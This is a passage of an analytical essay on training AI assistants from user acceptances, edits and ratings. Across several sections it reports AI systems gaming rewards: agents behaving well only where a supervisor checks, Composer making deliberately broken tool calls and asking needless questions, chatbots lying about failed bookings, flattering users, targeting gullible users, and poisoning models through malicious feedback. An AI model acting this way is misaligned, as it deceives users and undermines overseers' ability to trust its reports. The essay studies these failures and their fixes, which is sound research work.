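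To test these predictions, Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 and 3 respectively. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3.

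Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these rules.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
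| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa happened to start with the intended behaviour, then switched to policies that received less reward. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay in simulation, where nobody intervened, because the supervisor would stop it in reality. The evolution strategy received the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor looked.

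Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because these algorithms make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. With a writing assistant, though, the supervisor is the user, who would have to keep making the same edit until the developer corrected the reward.

The algorithms also split into two groups when Langlois and Everitt ran them on versions of two tests by Leike and colleagues. In the off-switch test, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In the other test, the robot could drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its moves were then random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores modifications therefore also fails to avoid the ones it should.

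A developer can get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing which action the software records. If it records the action before the modification, the modification becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning adapts to it. Suppose an email program strips out tables before sending. The assistant should learn not to write tables without learning to avoid the user's edits, so the software should record the text after the user edits it and before the program removes the tables.

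Many of the systems described so far record the suggestion instead. Dieckow and Murena's planner, for example, deliberately treats the user as part of the environment. The same method would find the best time to avoid an edit.

Cursor uses policy gradient methods instead of Q-learning, both for its autocomplete model and for the newer version of its coding agent in the simulated training that its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. In another experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave several algorithms a choice of three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and modified their choices so that the actions a policy favoured were the least likely to take effect. A basic policy gradient method earned an average of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Langlois and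 Everitt left the explanation to future work.

If the software records the suggestion, however, the usual policy gradient formula applies. An update then favours whichever action earns more reward after the user has responded. In the paragraph example, waiting earns 9 and suggesting earns 6, so the assistant would learn to wait.

### When acceptance is the reward

All of this assumes that the reward measures the text that takes effect. If the reward is instead acceptance or low edit cost, even Q-learning does not prevent the assistant from learning to avoid rejection and editing.

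The reason is that edit cost measures how much the user changed the draft, so the developer can't calculate it from the edited version alone. To use it as a reward, the developer has to record the draft as the action and the user's edit as something that happens afterward. The model is then an ordinary MDP, in which the user modifies no actions, and all the objectives have the same best policy. That policy avoids edits wherever doing so doesn't give up too much other reward.

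Suppose the user would change seven tokens of the paragraph now and none later, and waiting carries a penalty equal to changing one token. Suggesting now has a value of −7 and waiting has a value of −1, so an assistant trained with Q-learning, either form of Sarsa or the evolution strategy waits. If the assistant can stay silent without penalty, silence has a value of 0, which is higher than either. These results follow from the definitions, and Langlois and Everitt did not test them. The assistant doesn't need any representation of the user or of being corrected, because training only has to make the choices that were followed by fewer edits more probable.

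### How Composer escaped bad rewards

Cursor found two examples in Composer, its coding agent. Unlike autocomplete, Composer responds to requests, using tools to read files, run commands and change code. Cursor trains it in the same kind of live cycle as Tab, using billions of tokens of interactions each time, and tests each new version for regressions before release. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues write that this keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, and that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

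Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, such as with a malformed command. Composer then learned to make broken tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them.

Discarding an example has the same effect on a simple policy gradient update as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is less than the zero for a discarded broken call. Training therefore makes honest attempts less probable and broken calls more probable, since the probabilities must add up to one. On a task with a 70% chance of success, honest attempts have an expected reward of 0.4, so the model keeps making them. The broken calls therefore appear on the hard tasks, as Cursor observed.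 Deleting interrupted episodes causes a similar bias, since in both cases the developer drops data in a way that hides bad outcomes.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. In this example, a penalty of 0.2 would be too small, because a broken call would still have a higher expected reward than a real attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success. A penalty of 1, the same as for failure, would be large enough.

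The other, less obvious exploit was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of these questions were presumably useful, and Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But they found that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply.

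Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one earns −1 and a question earns 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of being good, its expected reward is −0.2, so asking is better. Asking is sensible if the answer raises that chance to 80%, which makes the edit's expected reward 0.6. But a pointless question also earns 0, and the assistant can ask another one on the next turn. If each question earns −0.3 instead, a pointless question is worse than trying the edit, while a useful question followed by the edit has an expected total reward of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the rate of editing was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it, but did not publish the new formula.

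Cursor Tab also gets a reward of zero for showing nothing, and its developers wanted it to show fewer suggestions. A programmer who sees no autocomplete suggestion keeps typing, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets a question back still has the bug. Whether abstention is good judgement or an exploit therefore depends on what the user loses by it, and neither acceptance rate nor edit cost measures that loss. Laidlaw and colleagues' first building assistant, which learned to build almost nothing, had a similar problem.

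### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, since every step from collecting data to calculating the score can contain a flaw. But they argue that these exploits are also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each exploit helps reveal a flaw that needs fixing.

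Some evidence supports this. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano said that the model can sometimes detect when it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there to get a better reward. Training on live use removes the simulated environment. Cursor also found and fixed both of Composer's exploits.

But the clarifying questions are evidence against the stronger version of the argument. Real users were responding to Composer throughout, and training still pushed it towards asking more. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which the reward did not keep from falling. Users' frustration helps only if it lowers the reward or affects another measure the developer monitors.

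Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one, it worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found both cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents. The difference between live and simulated training is smaller than Jackson and colleagues suggest, because developers needed evidence from outside the reward in both.

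The published results don't settle whether live training made Composer more helpful. In an A/B test comparing the newly trained model with the old one, Composer 1.5's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. But if an agent avoided difficult edits, a larger share of its edits would also remain, and users might send fewer complaints about bad code. To rule this out, Cursor would need to report how many requests each version completed out of all those it received, including the ones it answered only with a question.

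Outsiders can't check how the reward treats such cases. Cassano said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response, but would not describe the reward used to train Composer 2.

Live training also makes it harder to identify avoidance from the reward alone. In a simulation, the developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. If most attempts succeed, one that ends in a needless question or a broken tool call stands out. A real user sees only one attempt, so the developer has no others to compare it with. Users will also stop using a model that isn't reasonably good from the start, so Cassano regards live training as a way to improve a working model rather than build one from nothing.

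Separate tests can fill part of this gap. Cursor's technical report lists one test of how Composer handles ambiguous requests and another for questions where it should not change the code. Together, such tests can detect both an agent that asks too many questions and one that edits too readily. The report also describes extra penalties for poor tool use during simulated training, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Cursor added further rewards when it noticed unwanted behaviors, including long passages of reasoning in code comments.

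A penalty at the end of a session may be too weak to correct one bad step. *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that a single failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. To address this, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities there without the hint. This makes the correction more precise, but a person or program must first recognise the step as a mistake.

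Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer before users respond. Feedback will then be less frequent, so an exploit may go unnoticed for longer, and it will be harder to tell which of many steps earned the reward. But the user will be judging a complete piece of work instead of a single edit, and is more likely to notice if part of it is missing.

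## Acceptance won by flattery or deception

An assistant that stays silent, asks a question or waits for a busy moment leaves the user's opinion of its work alone. The third premise also fails if the assistant wins acceptances by changing what the user believes, feels or can see. Someone using a writing assistant on a job application could meet three versions of this:

- Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. The applicant is proud of a rambling opening paragraph, so the assistant suggests moving one comma and calls the rest excellent.
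- Deception means causing a false belief in order to get some other result. The assistant suggests a sentence about an award the employer has won and says it checked the employer's website, although the search failed.
- A preference shift changes the standard by which the user judges. The applicant dislikes the phrase "passionate about", but after the assistant has suggested it in 20 letters, they think that applications ought to sound like that.

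The applicant accepts all three suggestions. They accept the first because it agrees with an opinion they already had. They would reject the second if they could see the search result. They would still accept the third with full information, because they now like the phrase.

### Training on simulated approval

In the founding experiment on this problem, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot, on the approval of simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each round, the current model held a batch of conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations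 counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these and started the next round with the updated version.

The conversations came from four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling or flight booking, with about 128,000 different openings:

- In therapy-talk, users describe a harmful habit and want encouragement to continue.
- In booking-assistance, users ask for a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool returns an error that they cannot see.
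- In action-advice, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- In political-questions, users ask about a controversial topic in a way that reveals their own view.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In therapy-talk, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets asked whether to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model called the plan clever and advised keeping a close eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. In action-advice, the model left out the risks, and in political-questions it agreed even with extreme views.

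In the booking-assistance task, users tended to give a poor rating when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to ignore the error and ask for more details. The same training also made larger models from another family, Gemma 2, more harmful.

### Targeting a small minority

Williams and colleagues call users gameable if harmful tactics can get them to give positive feedback. At first every simulated user was gameable, which is unrealistic for therapy-talk because many people would rather hear a useful truth. The researchers therefore reran that setting with both gameable and non-gameable users. The chatbot had notes about each user, like those its memory might hold, that described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

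Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. To see why the majority offers no protection, suppose encouragement gets a reward of 1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else. An assistant that couldn't tell them apart would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 by encouraging everybody, so training would stop this behavior. If the notes identify the gameable users, the assistant can encourage only them and get a reward of 1 each time, while the other 98% never see a response they would object to.

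The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster. In another version, the openings were identical and the model had to infer the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

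A writing or coding assistant often has better clues than these, because it can read the user's documents and past responses. If its context shows that a user accepts every suggestion within a second, training on acceptances could lead it to do careless work for that user while still working carefully for users who check.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process, with two public datasets supplying up to 75% of the training examples. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly.

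They also had a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

In booking-assistance, the judge could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often missed this, and users would find it harder to recognise than a ticket that doesn't exist.

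Scores on three standard evaluations hardly changed for most of the trained models, and did not change at all for the one trained with 2% gameable users. One sycophancy test checks whether a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user states an opinion, and another checks whether its comments on a poem or argument become kinder when the user claims to like it. The third, a toxicity test, asks the model to complete sentences. The evaluation prompts contained neither the clues nor the situations that triggered the harmful behaviour. Models trained with added safety data sometimes scored better than the original model while still encouraging harmful habits.

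However, the behaviour carried over to sub-environments that the model had not trained on, and sometimes to other settings. The model trained on action-advice also lied about bookings.

Reading a model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write down its reasons before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer.

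### From ratings to acceptances and edits

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people. The booking tool always failed, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their action-advice setup is unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would respond like the simulated ones.

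That is plausible, but the simulated users were language models playing a role. Suh and colleagues found that real people liked an assistant trained with such a user no better than the untrained one, so tactics that please simulated users may not work on people. However, Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

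Acceptance differs from a thumbs up, which is also a comment on the assistant, because it puts the assistant's text into the user's own work. The booking result applies best to acceptance because it depends on what users can see rather than on their gullibility. A coding agent might propose a change and report that all the tests pass without having run them. A user who sees only the summary has a reason to accept. If the user accepts the change unedited, training on acceptance, edit cost or the accepted text would reinforce the false report, and DPO would not correct it because it ignores unchanged drafts.

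The problem of short-term approval also applies to edits. Someone who is angry with a colleague may send the assistant's equally angry draft unchanged and regret it the next day, after the software has recorded an empty edit.

The parallel with encouraging harmful wishes is weaker. A five-word autocomplete suggestion has little room for flattery, and praising the user doesn't make an unsuitable sentence fit the letter. Users who must sign a text or run the code also have more reason to object to a bad suggestion than someone who only wants reassurance. This protection is weakest when faults stay hidden. For example, a function that catches every error and returns a default value will run and may pass its tests, so the programmer may not discover the fault until the results turn out to be wrong.

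The problem could be worse for acceptances than for ratings. People rarely rate a chatbot's messages, but almost every suggestion gets some response, so even a small group of users who can be flattered or deceived would supply a lot of training data.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

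The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have tipped the model towards sycophancy when combined. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

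A modest change in reward weights can suddenly change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.3 and 0.8. If the thumbs ratings have a weight of w and the main reward has a weight of 1 − w, the honest answer scores 1 − 0.7w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.2w. The honest answer scores higher until w reaches about 0.44, and the flattering one scores higher above that. Two changes that each raise w from 0.3 to 0.4 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would raise it to 0.5, where the flattering answer wins.

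OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the mistake. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. In an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, people who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it based on that result. Its A/B tests measure usage and side-by-side preferences, but they also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped make the model sycophantic.

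OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the GPT‑4o update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that OpenAI would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block a release on the basis of qualitative evidence even when A/B results are good.

### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has published an experiment that isolates the effect of user feedback better than the GPT-4o update did. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a model to predict the probability of a heart, then used its predictions as a third reward alongside helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in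 the weight of this reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also started saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, and in one conversation it did so after every message. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

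The predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier models, none of which had trained on it. It also correctly predicted that the new versions would get more hearts. Han and colleagues had found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated overall, but this did not hold for the new versions. The predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the version with the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness score.

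In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later report from Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) advise against using such predictions directly as a reward. They describe 15 versions of a model for social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a small study, they found several biases in models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs up or continue the conversation. Users tend to rate final answers but not clarifying questions, so the predictions favour long answers over questions. Composer's reward had the opposite bias, favouring questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and their reactions to earlier messages can influence the score for the latest one.

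Nie and colleagues had another warning from the twelfth version of their model, when engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. A reward model trained on user traffic rated that version above the previous one 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The team now aims to keep such win rates below 65%. It uses predicted user reactions only to help choose which of several answers to include in the training data. This limits how far the model can exploit errors in the predictions, but Meta still measures success by engagement, which could rise because people enjoy flattery.

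Meta's two reports show that rewarding a model for real users' reactions pushed it towards cheerfulness, farewells and fewer questions, even with other rewards in place. Neither describes anything as extreme as the advice in therapy-talk.

### When the user sees only part of the result

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain mathematically why training goes wrong when results are hidden from the person giving feedback. In their model, the person sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, of a sequence of states s. From this they form a belief about what happened and the value they expect it to have, G_obs(s). The true value is G(s). Standard training on human feedback is designed as if the person saw everything, so it maximises the average of G_obs instead of the average of G.

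A person can overestimate or underestimate the result. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive. For any policy,

average G_obs = average G + average overestimation − average underestimation

If the policy that looks best has a higher average G_obs but a lower average G than the policy that is best, it must make people overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the assistant gives up real value to make a better impression. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The result also applies to DPO.

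One of their examples involves an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −7 because it is harder to fix. Showing errors is then worth 2.5 on average and hiding them 1.5. When the log is empty, the user assigns probability h to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. Hiding errors appears to be worth

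0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−7h) = 5 − 3.5h

This is more than 2.5 whenever h is below about 71%. So a user who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure will still reward the assistant for hiding errors.

Modelling what users can see helps in some cases. In four small tests, Lang and colleagues found that standard training never produced the best policy, while a method given the user's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. The method can fail because different goals may lead to the same feedback. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, no number of ratings will reveal how much the user minds the suppression.

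The theory assumes that observations depend only on what happened, but in the booking experiment the assistant wrote the confirmation itself. Lang and colleagues mention assistants that misreport their own results as a further problem. Users of a coding agent likewise rely on the agent's own summary of its changes, unless the software shows them the test results directly.

### Which version of the user counts

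Showing users everything does not prevent an assistant from shifting their preferences, because they sincerely approve of the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this with a dynamic-reward MDP, which adds to the usual model a set of mental states θ, each with its own reward function R_θ. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state and mental state, so the assistant's action can change how the user will judge later actions.

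Suppose a user values each plain suggestion at 1 and each florid one at −1. After one florid suggestion, their taste changes, and they value florid suggestions at 2 and plain ones at 0. The table gives the total value of ten suggestions.

| Judged by | All plain | All florid |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at the start | 10 | −10 |
| The user's taste at each moment | 10 | 17 |
| The user's taste at the end | 10 | 20 |

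An acceptance records the user's taste at that moment, so an assistant rewarded for acceptances over a long period would do best by changing that taste. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for users who have two possible states of mind and can't change back after moving from one to the other. An assistant that maximises reward as the user judges it at each moment will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it.

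Making an assistant plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. In this example, an assistant that counts only the next response suggests plain text, because the first florid suggestion reduces its reward by 1. But clickbait works immediately and loses people's trust later, so a system favours it unless it plans far enough ahead to count that loss. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI plans to do, could reduce flattery that users come to resent, but also increase the reward for changing what satisfies them.

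Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a flaw in each.

| What the assistant maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Reward as the user judges it at each moment | Favours making users easier to please |
| Reward as the user judges it at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Reward as the user judged it at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later user miserable |
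| Reward under the preferences users would have developed without the assistant | Gives up on helping them develop better ones |
| Moment-by-moment reward, with no influence on preferences allowed | May leave almost nothing the assistant can do |
| Only the immediate reward | Still favours influence that works at once, and limits what the assistant can achieve |
| Reward under one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
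| An efficient policy that every version of the user prefers, or finds equal, to no assistance | Inaction may be the only such policy |

Serving only a user's original preferences has risks, because people often have good reasons to change what they prefer. A student who likes long words may want a writing assistant because it could teach them to prefer short ones. Satisfying an original preference can also make the person unhappy later. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served only that ambition would keep him writing poetry despite his unhappiness.

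The last answer in the table would rule out showing this user only florid text, since the original user would rather have no suggestions than florid ones. It allows plain text, because the original user likes it and the changed user is indifferent to it. If the changed user disliked plain text, the answer would rule that out too. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best policy will work everywhere, but note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

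How much assistants shift preferences in practice is a separate question. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people respond to manipulative chatbot designs, used single interactions and left open whether repeated flattery gradually changes users' trust or decisions. For writing assistants, edit data alone can't answer the question, because when someone makes fewer edits each month, the assistant may have learned their taste or they may have adopted the assistant's. A developer could check by comparing what users write without suggestions at the start with what they write without them several months later. If their writing has moved towards the assistant's usual style, some of the drop in edits probably comes from a change in the user.

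## Strategic users and the limits of correcting a corrupted signal

Users can also try to influence the assistant. Someone who knows that it learns from their responses may accept, reject or edit a suggestion to change what it suggests later. The response then no longer reflects only what they think of the suggestion, so the sincerity part of the second premise fails. People might do this for different reasons:

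- A user who shares a model with others may exaggerate to pull it towards their own taste. A programmer who wants slightly fewer comments in suggested code might delete all of them.
- A user may want to train their own assistant, and accept a mediocre draft because it is better than yesterday's.
- An attacker may want to change what other people receive, for example by making a coding assistant suggest insecure code.

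*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found strategic behaviour in a lab experiment on recommendations. People behaved significantly differently depending on what they had heard about how the algorithm worked. Some wanted to help the algorithm, and others wanted to hide information from it. Acting insincerely usually takes more effort with a writing assistant, because a user who accepts a bad sentence to influence later suggestions has to remove it before sending the email.

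### Training one's own assistant

People who train a learner often respond to its progress. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants praised or punished a virtual dog. The dog behaved badly, fairly well or well in the first two rounds, then fairly well at the start of the last round. Its earlier behavior affected whether people praised or punished it at that point. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes a similar pattern in which people reward a small improvement generously, then stop once the learner makes it consistently.

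If a user accepts a draft to encourage the assistant, a developer who treats the acceptance as a judgement of the draft's quality will overrate the draft. The assistant will then seem to have got worse when the user stops encouraging it. The survey describes an algorithm called COACH that instead treats feedback as a comparison with the learner's usual behaviour. This helps only if users give feedback that way.

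Users may also overshoot. Suppose an assistant's formality is at 0, the user wants 1, and the assistant moves halfway towards each edited version. Editing a draft to 1 moves the assistant to 0.5, but editing it to 2 moves the assistant to 1 in one step.

### Exaggeration in a shared model

When users share a model, one user's exaggeration can make the result worse for the others. Suppose three programmers share an assistant, and the developer sets the amount of commenting to the average of what they ask for. Two want 0 and the third wants 1, so the average is 1/3 if they all answer sincerely. If the third asks for 3 instead, the average rises to 1, which is what that programmer wants. The other two can bring it back to 0 by asking for −1.5 each, but then none of the three requests matches what the person making it wants.

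Pretending to dislike something can sway the outcome as effectively as exaggerating a preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits two people who share a writing assistant. One cares only about brevity and the other only about politeness. Draft A scores 1/2 on both, while draft B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on politeness. If both people answer sincerely, A has a total value of 1 and B has 3/4, so the algorithm chooses A. But if the first person pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity, the two opinions on politeness cancel out, A's total falls to 1/2, and B wins. The first person's satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second person's falls from 1/2 to 0.

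A learning method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misrepresenting their preferences. The median has this property in the commenting example because it is 0 whether the third programmer asks for 1, 3 or 300. But it also ignores sincere differences in how much people care, so it stays at 0 even if the third programmer can't follow the code without comments and the others barely notice them. If each person's dissatisfaction is the square of their distance from what they want, total dissatisfaction is 2/3 at the average and 1 at the median.

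Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in general. With k people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total satisfaction. The proof uses a classic voting result, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and either approach can produce a terrible outcome for the group.

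They then show that a median can do much better under extra assumptions. Their method estimates how much each person values each feature of a response, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. If each person gives four times as many comparisons, the most anyone can gain by lying is halved. But the assistant must be able to set every feature independently, which is impossible if, say, a reply can't be both very short and very thorough. The proof also relies on the median approaching the average as more people join, which would not happen if two-thirds of them valued a feature at 0 and one-third valued it at 1.

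Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary training on pooled comparisons. They prove that, on average, it has the same effect as picking a random rater for each question and following that person's choice. If raters always choose the option they prefer, this is strategyproof, because a choice between two answers records only which one the rater prefers, so raters cannot exaggerate how much they prefer it. By contrast, the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues found open to manipulation estimate how strongly each person feels.

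The loss of satisfaction can again be unlimited in the worst case, when a few people care a great deal and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Still, some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

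This result is hard to apply to acceptances. It requires that a person's influence not depend on how they respond, but someone who triggers and answers a hundred times as many suggestions supplies a hundred times as much data. A developer could give every user equal weight, but people could then open more accounts to gain influence. Edits bring back the problem of exaggeration, because users can make them as large as they like.

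### Poisoning through ordinary feedback

An attacker has a stronger motive to distort the signal than a user with unusual tastes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person with an ordinary account could change a model for everyone, using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They trained small open models on a mixture of simulated malicious ratings and ordinary feedback.

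When 200 of the 2,000 examples were malicious, the model endorsed claims about an invented animal on as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In a separate test, the trained model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would miss the problem.

The attack still worked when ordinary feedback far outnumbered malicious feedback. With 100 malicious examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious ratings all push in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other subjects and so doesn't cancel them. If so, developers should limit how many responses they use from any one account instead of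 relying on other users to outnumber an attacker.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to state the false information in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, the model stated it in only 16% of answers. Training with DPO instead of KTO also produced a much smaller shift in the multiple-choice answers. The study could not test the safeguards that commercial developers use.

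Training on edits could be riskier than training on ratings. Someone who rates an answer can reinforce only text that the model produced, but someone who edits a draft can add their own. When Hillel and colleagues put false statements directly into the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. Supervised fine-tuning on edited text is closer to this than training on ratings is, unless the developer checks the edits first.

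### Why more of the same feedback may not help

The corrupt-reward MDP gives a general way to describe feedback that is wrong for any of these reasons, or because the assistant has misled the user. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start with an ordinary MDP whose true reward in state s is R(s), between 0 and 1. They add a corruption function C, which may be different in every state. The learner sees only

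R_obs(s) = C(s, R(s))

but its performance depends on R(s). Its regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for someone who knew R.

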